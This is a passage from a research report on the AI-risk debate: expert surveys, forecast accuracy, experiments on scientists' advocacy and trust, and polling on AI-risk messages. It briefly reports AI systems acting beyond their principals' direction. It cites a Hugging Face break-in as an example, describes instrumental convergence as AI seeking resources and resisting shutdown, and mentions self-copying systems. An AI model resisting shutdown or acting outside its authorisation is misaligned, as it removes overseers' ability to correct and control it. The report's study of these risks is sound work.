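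In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10 percent or more, although most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI risk may have been more likely to respond. The survey still makes it hard to call the concern fringe, or to claim that most researchers expect disaster.

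Events since then have most weakened the sceptics' claim that language models cannot reason. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon solve famous open problems in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. The break-in at Hugging Face also weakens the claim that AI systems will do harm only when people direct them to. The argument about slow adoption has held up much better, because large effects on output and employment have not appeared.

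Few prominent sceptics have publicly changed their estimate of how likely catastrophe is, but some have changed their position on policy. Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and a year later helped lead the group that recommended incident reports and outside checks for the same companies. Researchers can support such measures without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. The UN panel's report is a similar compromise. It states that no member endorses every point, but Tucker and colleagues object that it should have set out where the 40 experts disagreed.

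### Present harms and catastrophe

Another dispute is over which AI harms should take priority. When Britain held its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, twelve organisations and individuals who had attended published a statement through the AI Now Institute. They acknowledged that frontier models might cause harm, but pointed to a decade of evidence about existing systems that discriminate, invade privacy, manage workers or decide who receives benefits. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws and to add liability, independent testing and sanctions. Only a small part of civil society had been invited, and the signatories warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on risk would concentrate its power further.

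Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly, so a debate about human survival may use up the one chance to pass a law. A spokesman for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, answered that analysts can and should discuss both human survival and present harms. Both claims are difficult to test because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the warnings. The warnings have not stopped action on present harms outside Congress. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, as Hashim and Irwin reported.

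The two groups' demands were never far apart. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, signed the 2023 statement, and independent testing has since become the main demand of people who fear loss of control. The joint declarations brought the demands closer. The call for red lines covered both mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration covered chatbots, jobs and liability as well as superintelligence. But the Paris declaration of November 2026 left out liability, which is roughly what the critics at Bletchley had feared.

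Tucker and colleagues complained in July 2026 that the UN panel covered the inequalities caused by existing AI much less thoroughly than catastrophe, and asked it to explain how it ranks its subjects. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the panel's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who design and train the systems. The risk is that a warning about what AI might do will distract from what companies decide. Campaigners could answer this criticism of framing without withdrawing any claim about loss of control, because a rule against dangerous systems has to bind the people who build them.

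### How the forecasts turned out

Warnings about AI depend partly on forecasts that it will soon become much more capable, and the people who expected fast progress have forecast well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most, and AI experts also expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but much less so than accusations of hype would suggest. What they promised in six months typically took between six and 18.

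The table includes two results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which found that the median forecast was close on most tests.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 (median forecaster) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills, end of 2025 (median forecaster) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
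| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems (over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

The hacking result matters most for warnings, because forecasters were furthest off on an ability that can do direct harm. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, and had predicted rapid progress himself. But he counted his own misses, including the 7 percent chance he gave AI of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027, and readers can compare the published forecasts with the results. By Todd's account, even *AI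 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, overestimated the pace only modestly, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted.

People who warn about AI have also been wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton now admits he was wrong about jobs, and that AI has made radiologists more productive without replacing them. The article appeared on a partisan site, but the example is fair and supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

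These results don't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Todd scored predictions about abilities, revenue and economic effects, and a person could be right about all three but wrong about the danger. The closest thing to a successful forecast of harm concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, which confirmed part of the mechanism researchers had described but not the outcome they fear.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. One researcher might put the risk at 10 percent over 25 years and another at 1 percent, with an equal chance each year. The first would have given three safe years a probability of 98.7 percent and the second 99.9 percent, so three safe years barely help to choose between them. Somebody who predicted a 50 percent chance within five years would have given three safe years only 66 percent, and deserves to lose some credibility.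 If the risk grows as systems become more capable, the early safe years are even weaker evidence.

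## Surveys and experiments on scientists who take positions

Many scientists stay out of policy debates because they fear losing the public's trust. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes another fear, that colleagues would doubt their objectivity. Surveys and experiments on public trust suggest that people mostly tolerate scientists who support a policy, but that supporting a political candidate does real damage to trust.

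### What people say they want

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 71,922 people, conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had a low average. Most respondents (78 percent) considered scientists qualified, but only 57 percent thought that most were honest, and only 42 percent thought that they paid attention to other people's views. Scientists are therefore more vulnerable to attacks on their honesty, such as the industry lobby's attack on Ben Santer, than to attacks on their competence.

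People were less sure about scientists' role in policy. *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (Marques, Mede and colleagues, 2025), a summary by members of the same team, reports that 49 percent thought scientists should actively advocate specific policies and 52 percent wanted them more involved in policymaking. About a fifth opposed each idea, and most of the rest were neutral. In Australia, 66 percent supported advocacy.

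Conservatives and people on the right were less keen on scientists' involvement. An American survey found that 67 percent of Democrats but 35 percent of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. But Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust in scientists and left-right political orientation in 41 countries, and people on the right trusted scientists more in parts of Eastern Europe, South-East Asia and Africa. They suggest that party leaders' attitudes may explain these differences better than ideology does.

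The figures probably overstate support for scientists' involvement. In several countries, including India, Nigeria and Ethiopia, the researchers ran the survey in English or French, so it probably over-represented educated people, who tend to favour such involvement. The question was also abstract, so respondents who said that scientists should advocate policies may have been imagining policies they already liked.

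### A climate scientist on Facebook

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested reactions to specific positions. In the summer of 2014 they showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. In one version, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, supported limits on emissions from coal power stations, or supported building more nuclear power stations.

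Five of the six versions left the scientist's credibility about the same, and the nuclear version lowered it slightly. Readers trusted him about equally when he set out several options, as Pielke's honest broker would, and when he called for limits on coal. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016), the researchers thought the loss came from the policy he chose, not from advocacy itself. A later experiment fits this explanation: climate scientists gained credibility when they wrote opinion articles suggesting education campaigns, but not when they also recommended regulation.

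The experiment was a weak test of whether advocacy reduces trust in scientists. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* (2017), one of the researchers notes that readers saw only the post, not the interview, and rated every version as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, which matches the stereotype of a scientist, and conservatives found him less credible whatever he said. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in the journal's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but said they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

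The study's finding rules out a collapse in credibility, but the study could also have missed a small loss of trust from each statement. If the researchers divided 1,200 people equally among the six versions, about 200 read each one. A comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations only about one time in three. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

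### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how learning this affected people's opinions of the journal. In an online experiment in July and August 2021, half of 4,260 American adults read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

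Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust in its knowledge rose by only 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality barely changed. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's view of the candidates.

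Zhang also measured behavior by letting participants choose articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had. The journal therefore lost some of the readers it most needed to persuade, during a surge of the Delta variant.

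The endorsement had no significant effect on whether people believed in human-caused climate change or thought climate scientists agree about it. It reduced trust in *Nature* two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure one had taken place. This suggests that the news itself changed their opinion of the journal, and that later endorsements might do less harm because people would expect them. Zhang questioned people only once, so the experiment doesn't show how long the distrust lasted. It also doesn't show how much trust *Nature* lost in 2020, since many Americans may never have heard about the endorsement.

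### Scientists who protest

The first evidence on protest came from the March for Science in April 2017. The Conversation had warned that conservatives might dismiss the marchers if they saw the event as a protest against President Trump. A survey taken just before and after the marches found that liberals' attitudes toward scientists had improved and conservatives' had worsened.

In an October 2024 experiment, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025, *Out of the labs and into the streets*) gave 2,856 Americans a newspaper article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In one version the protesters were ordinary citizens, in another an environmental scientist endorsed them, and in a third the scientist joined them.

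The scientist's part in the protest made no difference to trust in environmental scientists. The answers were 38 times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. Support for expanding offshore drilling didn't change either. Participants could win $100 and give some of it to an environmental group, and those who had read about a scientist gave about the same as those who hadn't. Republicans trusted scientists much less than Democrats did, but the scientist's involvement didn't widen the gap. The results may have depended on the scientist opposing oil drilling rather than opposing a politician.

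Every scientist in the experiment supported the protest, so it lacked a comparison with scientists who did not. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which Americans read profiles of two scientists, one an activist and one not. In the first study, 491 people rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who explained research to the public, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but just as persuasive. In the second, 636 people rated a scientist arrested for blocking trains as less competent and more hypocritical than one who taught and did research, and they also trusted the activist's field less.

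Thürmer and colleagues conclude that activism has small but reliable negative effects, and their design was better at finding small effects because each person judged both scientists. However, the profiles differed in more than activism. In the first study, the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", while the activist described little divide between research and politics. In the second, the non-activist "openly answers questions" and gives evidence-based information, and the activist's profile had nothing similar. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from these descriptions raising ratings of the non-activist, rather than from activism lowering ratings of the activist.

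Joining a protest may also have benefits. In another experiment, college students worried more about climate change after reading about a scientist who had been arrested at a protest, and did not consider the scientist less credible. But the students were mostly left-leaning and sympathetic to environmental action. Dablander and colleagues used a more varied sample and found no gain in support for the protesters or their cause. A scientist who joins a protest therefore seems to risk little trust but also to persuade few people.

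### Telling people that scientists agree

Scientists can also speak as a group. A consensus message tells the public how many experts agree on a finding. The usual example is that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Such messages are meant to correct the common belief that scientists are more divided than they are.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, gave 10,527 people one of three texts. One group read the usual message, that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Another read the same message with the added statement that 88 percent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The control group's text contained neither message. Before reading, 72 percent of participants underestimated the 97 percent agreement,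 and the average estimate across the whole sample was about 12 percentage points too low.

The table gives the effect of each message in standard deviations. The last column converts the effect of the usual message into how many readers out of 100 would score higher than the average person in the control group. With no effect, the number would be 50.

| Outcome | Usual message | Longer message | Readers above the control average |
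|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.47 | 68 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.09 | 54 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.07 | 52 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 0.04 | 52 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 | 51 |

Readers accepted the number, but their own beliefs changed only slightly and their support for action hardly at all. The 95 percent confidence interval for support runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so even the upper end is tiny. A review combining earlier experiments also found no effect on policy support, though some American studies have reported one. Adding the 88 percent figure didn't help, perhaps because most people could already estimate it fairly accurately.

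Unlike *Nature*'s endorsement, the usual message did not polarise people. It corrected estimates most among people who trusted climate scientists less, and slightly more among people on the right, mainly because their estimates started lower. But the samples were not representative. Researchers recruited whoever they could reach, 68 percent of participants had a university degree, and only nine participants were from Lebanon.

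*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison of a consensus message and ten other approaches, conducted in 63 countries. The project's data paper, *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, reports 59,508 eligible participants. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief the most, by 2.3 percent. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 percent. Frightening or upsetting information raised people's willingness to share a climate post by 12.1 percent. But no approach got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and several made them do less.

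*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison, found that some approaches motivated people to act. Telling people the size of their carbon footprint, an approach BP first promoted and the EPA and WWF have also recommended, did not.

### How this fits the case histories

The experiments on consensus messages help explain why governments' commitments did not grow firmer as the IPCC's statements did. If the public can learn that almost all scientists agree and still want no more action than before, stronger agreement is unlikely to put much new pressure on governments. Unanimous expert advice can also be wrong, as it was on swine flu in 1976.

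Grethe Østern's open campaigning for a ban on cluster munitions likewise did not stop the M85 study from influencing delegates in Vienna. Kotcher's results suggest that her position may not have reduced trust in the study much. But delegates had a better reason to believe it, because they could check the arithmetic and question the researchers, while readers in Kotcher's experiment had only a biography and a Facebook post of a few sentences.

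Most of these experiments used invented speakers with no past mistakes or opponents, while real scientists who take a position may have both. Van Sebille and colleagues (2026) point out in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* that earlier research mostly asked very general questions or used hypothetical posts, and rarely studied places where scientists and the public answer each other.

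Each experiment also showed people a message once, while campaigns repeat theirs for years. Repetition could make a small effect grow or make people stop noticing the message, and these experiments can't show which.

None of the main experiments on advocacy tested a scientist who stood to gain money or power from the policy, although that is what critics of AI warnings complain about most. None tested a speaker like the retired generals, who criticised a weapon their own profession used. The closest evidence is *Values in environmental research*, which reports two experiments on scientists who stated their values openly. Doing so could reduce their credibility, but the effect depended partly on whether their conclusions went against those values, whether the reader shared the values, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy.

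A government may ignore scientists even when the public trusts them. The United States ranked twelfth of the 68 countries for trust, according to the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science* (2025), but the EPA repealed its finding on greenhouse gases a year later. Cologna and colleagues warn that even a small group that distrusts scientists can affect policy if it includes people in power. None of these experiments tested how such people respond to an expert's warning.

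## Surveys and experiments on messages about AI risk

Most Americans already worry about AI, so people who warn about it need to make that concern matter to voters and legislators. Researchers have only begun to test which messages might do that.

### How the question affects the answer

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27 percent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

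The worried share was almost the same in February, at 63 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). But 16 percent were not sure, and only 19 percent thought the pace was about right. People who are unsure seem to call the pace acceptable when a survey doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys about AI in general. It leaves out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel and found 3 percent.

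More people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone and found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm and 34 percent more good. The negative shares are close, but the positive share was nearly four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll, which had no popular middle answer. The two questions differ, but Americans who like AI probably hold that view less firmly than those who don't.

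The most dramatic figure comes from a September poll in which Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73 percent of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but people can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely or being willing to give up much to prevent it, and respondents did not have to answer either question.

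Differences between the parties over AI may be growing. In YouGov's (2026) poll at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the shares were 76 and 54 percent. The pollsters used different methods, so some of the change may not be real. But YouGov also found a gap in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). By then President Trump was arguing against a slowdown, and his supporters may have followed him. Similar shares of both parties still want the government to keep AI under human control.

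### Outside the United States

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that excitement and nervousness about AI are nearly equal across 32 countries, and that the same people often feel both. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that adults under 35 were the most likely to be nervous (52 percent) and the most likely to be excited (56 percent). Britain is among the more anxious countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that products and services using AI made 62 percent of Britons nervous, compared with 50 percent on average, and excited 29 percent.

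Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes people in South-East Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Expectations are lower in Europe and North America. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that a Gallup poll found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

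The Ipsos findings matter for any treaty campaign, which would need the support of governments whose citizens mostly like the technology. They are weaker evidence of public views on loss of control, because Ipsos asked about products and services. Someone who enjoys a translation app can still want limits on systems that copy themselves.

### Why worry may not decide votes

When pollsters ask about AI alone, respondents don't have to weigh it against other issues, and they can rate every issue as important. About 8 in 10 respondents told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also rated the economy and the environment highly.

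AI does much worse when voters weigh it against other issues. In October, 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote in the congressional elections (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*). In an AP-NORC survey that did include AI, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

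Legislators' staff had reached the same conclusion by the spring. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 93 percent and AI or data centres by 6 percent, with almost no difference between the parties. The staff may have been wrong about voters, and they answered before the summer's break-ins. But their beliefs affect what a legislator spends time on, so the 6 percent is probably a better measure of political pressure than the 73 percent.

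Voters who want stricter AI rules also have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither. In July, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's AI policies. In a Fox News poll, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Yet Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in a survey of 1,320 adults, 65 percent said the government had done too little.

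Data centres are the exception. Large majorities of voters in November opposed building one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Their reasons seem practical. In an earlier Politico poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent would have supported a data centre in their area, but only 23 percent if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12 percent if it added $50. Asked for their biggest concern as AI improves, 29 percent chose electricity costs and 21 percent job losses.

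Keck and Sikkink thought campaigns needed a short chain of cause and effect, and a message about data centres' effect on electricity bills has one. But for people who fear losing control of AI, that message may lead to the wrong rule, because a town that refuses a data centre only moves it somewhere else.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether worry about future risks drives out worry about present ones among the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

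Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the average difference in ratings between the catastrophe group and the control group.

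| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few large differences could have arisen by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the two changes in the first row and the February rise in the second remained statistically significant. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not appear in the larger June experiment. The June results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points out of 10 unlikely for either the likelihood or the importance of present harms.

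Participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. This helps interpret the Quinnipiac figure, since people can be concerned about extinction and still think it less likely than losing a job. Consistent with the experiments, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of European attitudes, found that people who feared uncontrollable AI tended to be more concerned about misinformation, though a correlation can't establish which worry came first or whether either caused the other.

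The experiments do not answer every version of the objection. Participants were volunteers from an online panel, the kind of sample Roser excluded, although random assignment makes this less of a problem for comparing groups than for estimating national opinion. They also read the headlines only once. More importantly, the two subjects could still compete for newspaper space or Congress's time, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian worried, even if they do not compete in people's minds.

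### Which message, and from whom

Campaigners have also tested messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see themselves in the story. Their tests supported talking instead about harms close to daily life, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they had a reason to want a message that works but no obvious reason to prefer this one. However, a message that raises concern about chatbots and mental health may not raise support for limits on frontier models.

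Longer discussion may make the extinction warning more persuasive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event with a talk and a two-sided discussion. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if developers proceeded unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. After the event, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

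That is a large change for one evening, but there was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants. The audience was also unusual, since half of it had put the risk at 50 percent or more before anybody spoke.

Personal stories can also help, but they can draw attention away from the policy itself. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments with an AI tool that helps people imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. In a study about cuts to science funding, 13 percent of the responses that described a problem with the tool mentioned focusing on a personal predicament instead of the policy. The researchers also warn that "more specificity is not always more credible". Both points are relevant to campaigns that rely on a bereaved parent or a detailed scenario of the future, but the experiments were not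 about AI risk.

All these studies varied the message, and none compared speakers. This is a serious gap, because the broad coalition of 2026 assumed that unions, churches and parents could reach people whom computer scientists could not. An October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults gives some indirect support for that assumption. It found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). A pastor or a retired officer might therefore do better than scientists with some Republicans. But listeners might also decide that a pastor knows nothing about computers, which is the problem surgeons had when they talked about tactics.

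Researchers could settle much of this fairly cheaply with an experiment that attributes the same warning to an academic, a company executive, a retired officer, a member of the clergy and a parent. They would need about 390 people per speaker, or roughly 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two speakers. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than five times that total. The same design could compare giving a probability of disaster with saying only that nobody can rule it out.

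### Whether researchers agree enough for a consensus message

Surveys of AI researchers do not support a consensus figure as simple as the 97 percent for climate scientists. The newest surveys predate the summer of 2026, so they may understate current concern.

In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in early 2025, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. The sample is small, and experts can agree that researchers should be concerned without expecting a catastrophe themselves. Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in the second half of 2024, and 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with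 only 17 percent of the public. Campaigners who tell people what experts think could therefore reassure them.

The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues remains the largest, and it shows how much wording matters. One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group, asked for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

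Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. An earlier survey, from 2016, had also produced a median estimate of 5 percent for the probability of an extremely bad outcome. Hoes and Gilardi note that people now call such estimates "p(doom)", as if researchers had measured one quantity.

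Open letters can't replace surveys. Thousands of signatures show that many experts hold a view, but a consensus message also requires knowing how many read the letter and declined to sign, which nobody knows.

A narrower and more promising message is that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions. The UN's scientific panel has stated this, and some researchers who consider catastrophe unlikely could accept it, though nobody has yet counted how many do. Even an accurate count might change little, since telling people about the scientific agreement on climate change barely affected their support for action. Many Americans also already want more regulation of AI, so their beliefs about what experts think may not be what keeps them from acting.

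### Advice with and without tests

People who advise campaigners on AI often present tested and untested ideas with equal confidence. They have quite different support:

| Advice | Support |
|---|---|
| Do not avoid extinction for fear of hiding present harms | Tested on 10,800 people, for public concern only |
| Lead with jobs, relationships and mental health | Tested by campaigners |
| Explain the risk in person and take questions | One audience, without a control group |
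| Say how many experts agree | By analogy with climate change, where it did little for policy support |
| Find speakers who criticise their own profession | By analogy with the generals who opposed landmines |
| Add clergy, officers or parents to the scientists | Not compared in these experiments |
| Give a probability, or avoid giving one | Not compared in these experiments |

AI company executives are less like the generals than they seem, because their warnings may also serve as advertising. A researcher who has left a company and given up shares is a closer match and would be a sensible addition to the experiment on speakers.

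Future tests also need to measure a more demanding outcome than concern, which is already common. Researchers could ask participants to rank AI against the cost of living, choose between two candidates who differ on AI and on taxes, or send a real message to a legislator. A warning that raised concern from 73 to 80 percent but left AI on 6 percent of congressional staff's lists would achieve very little.
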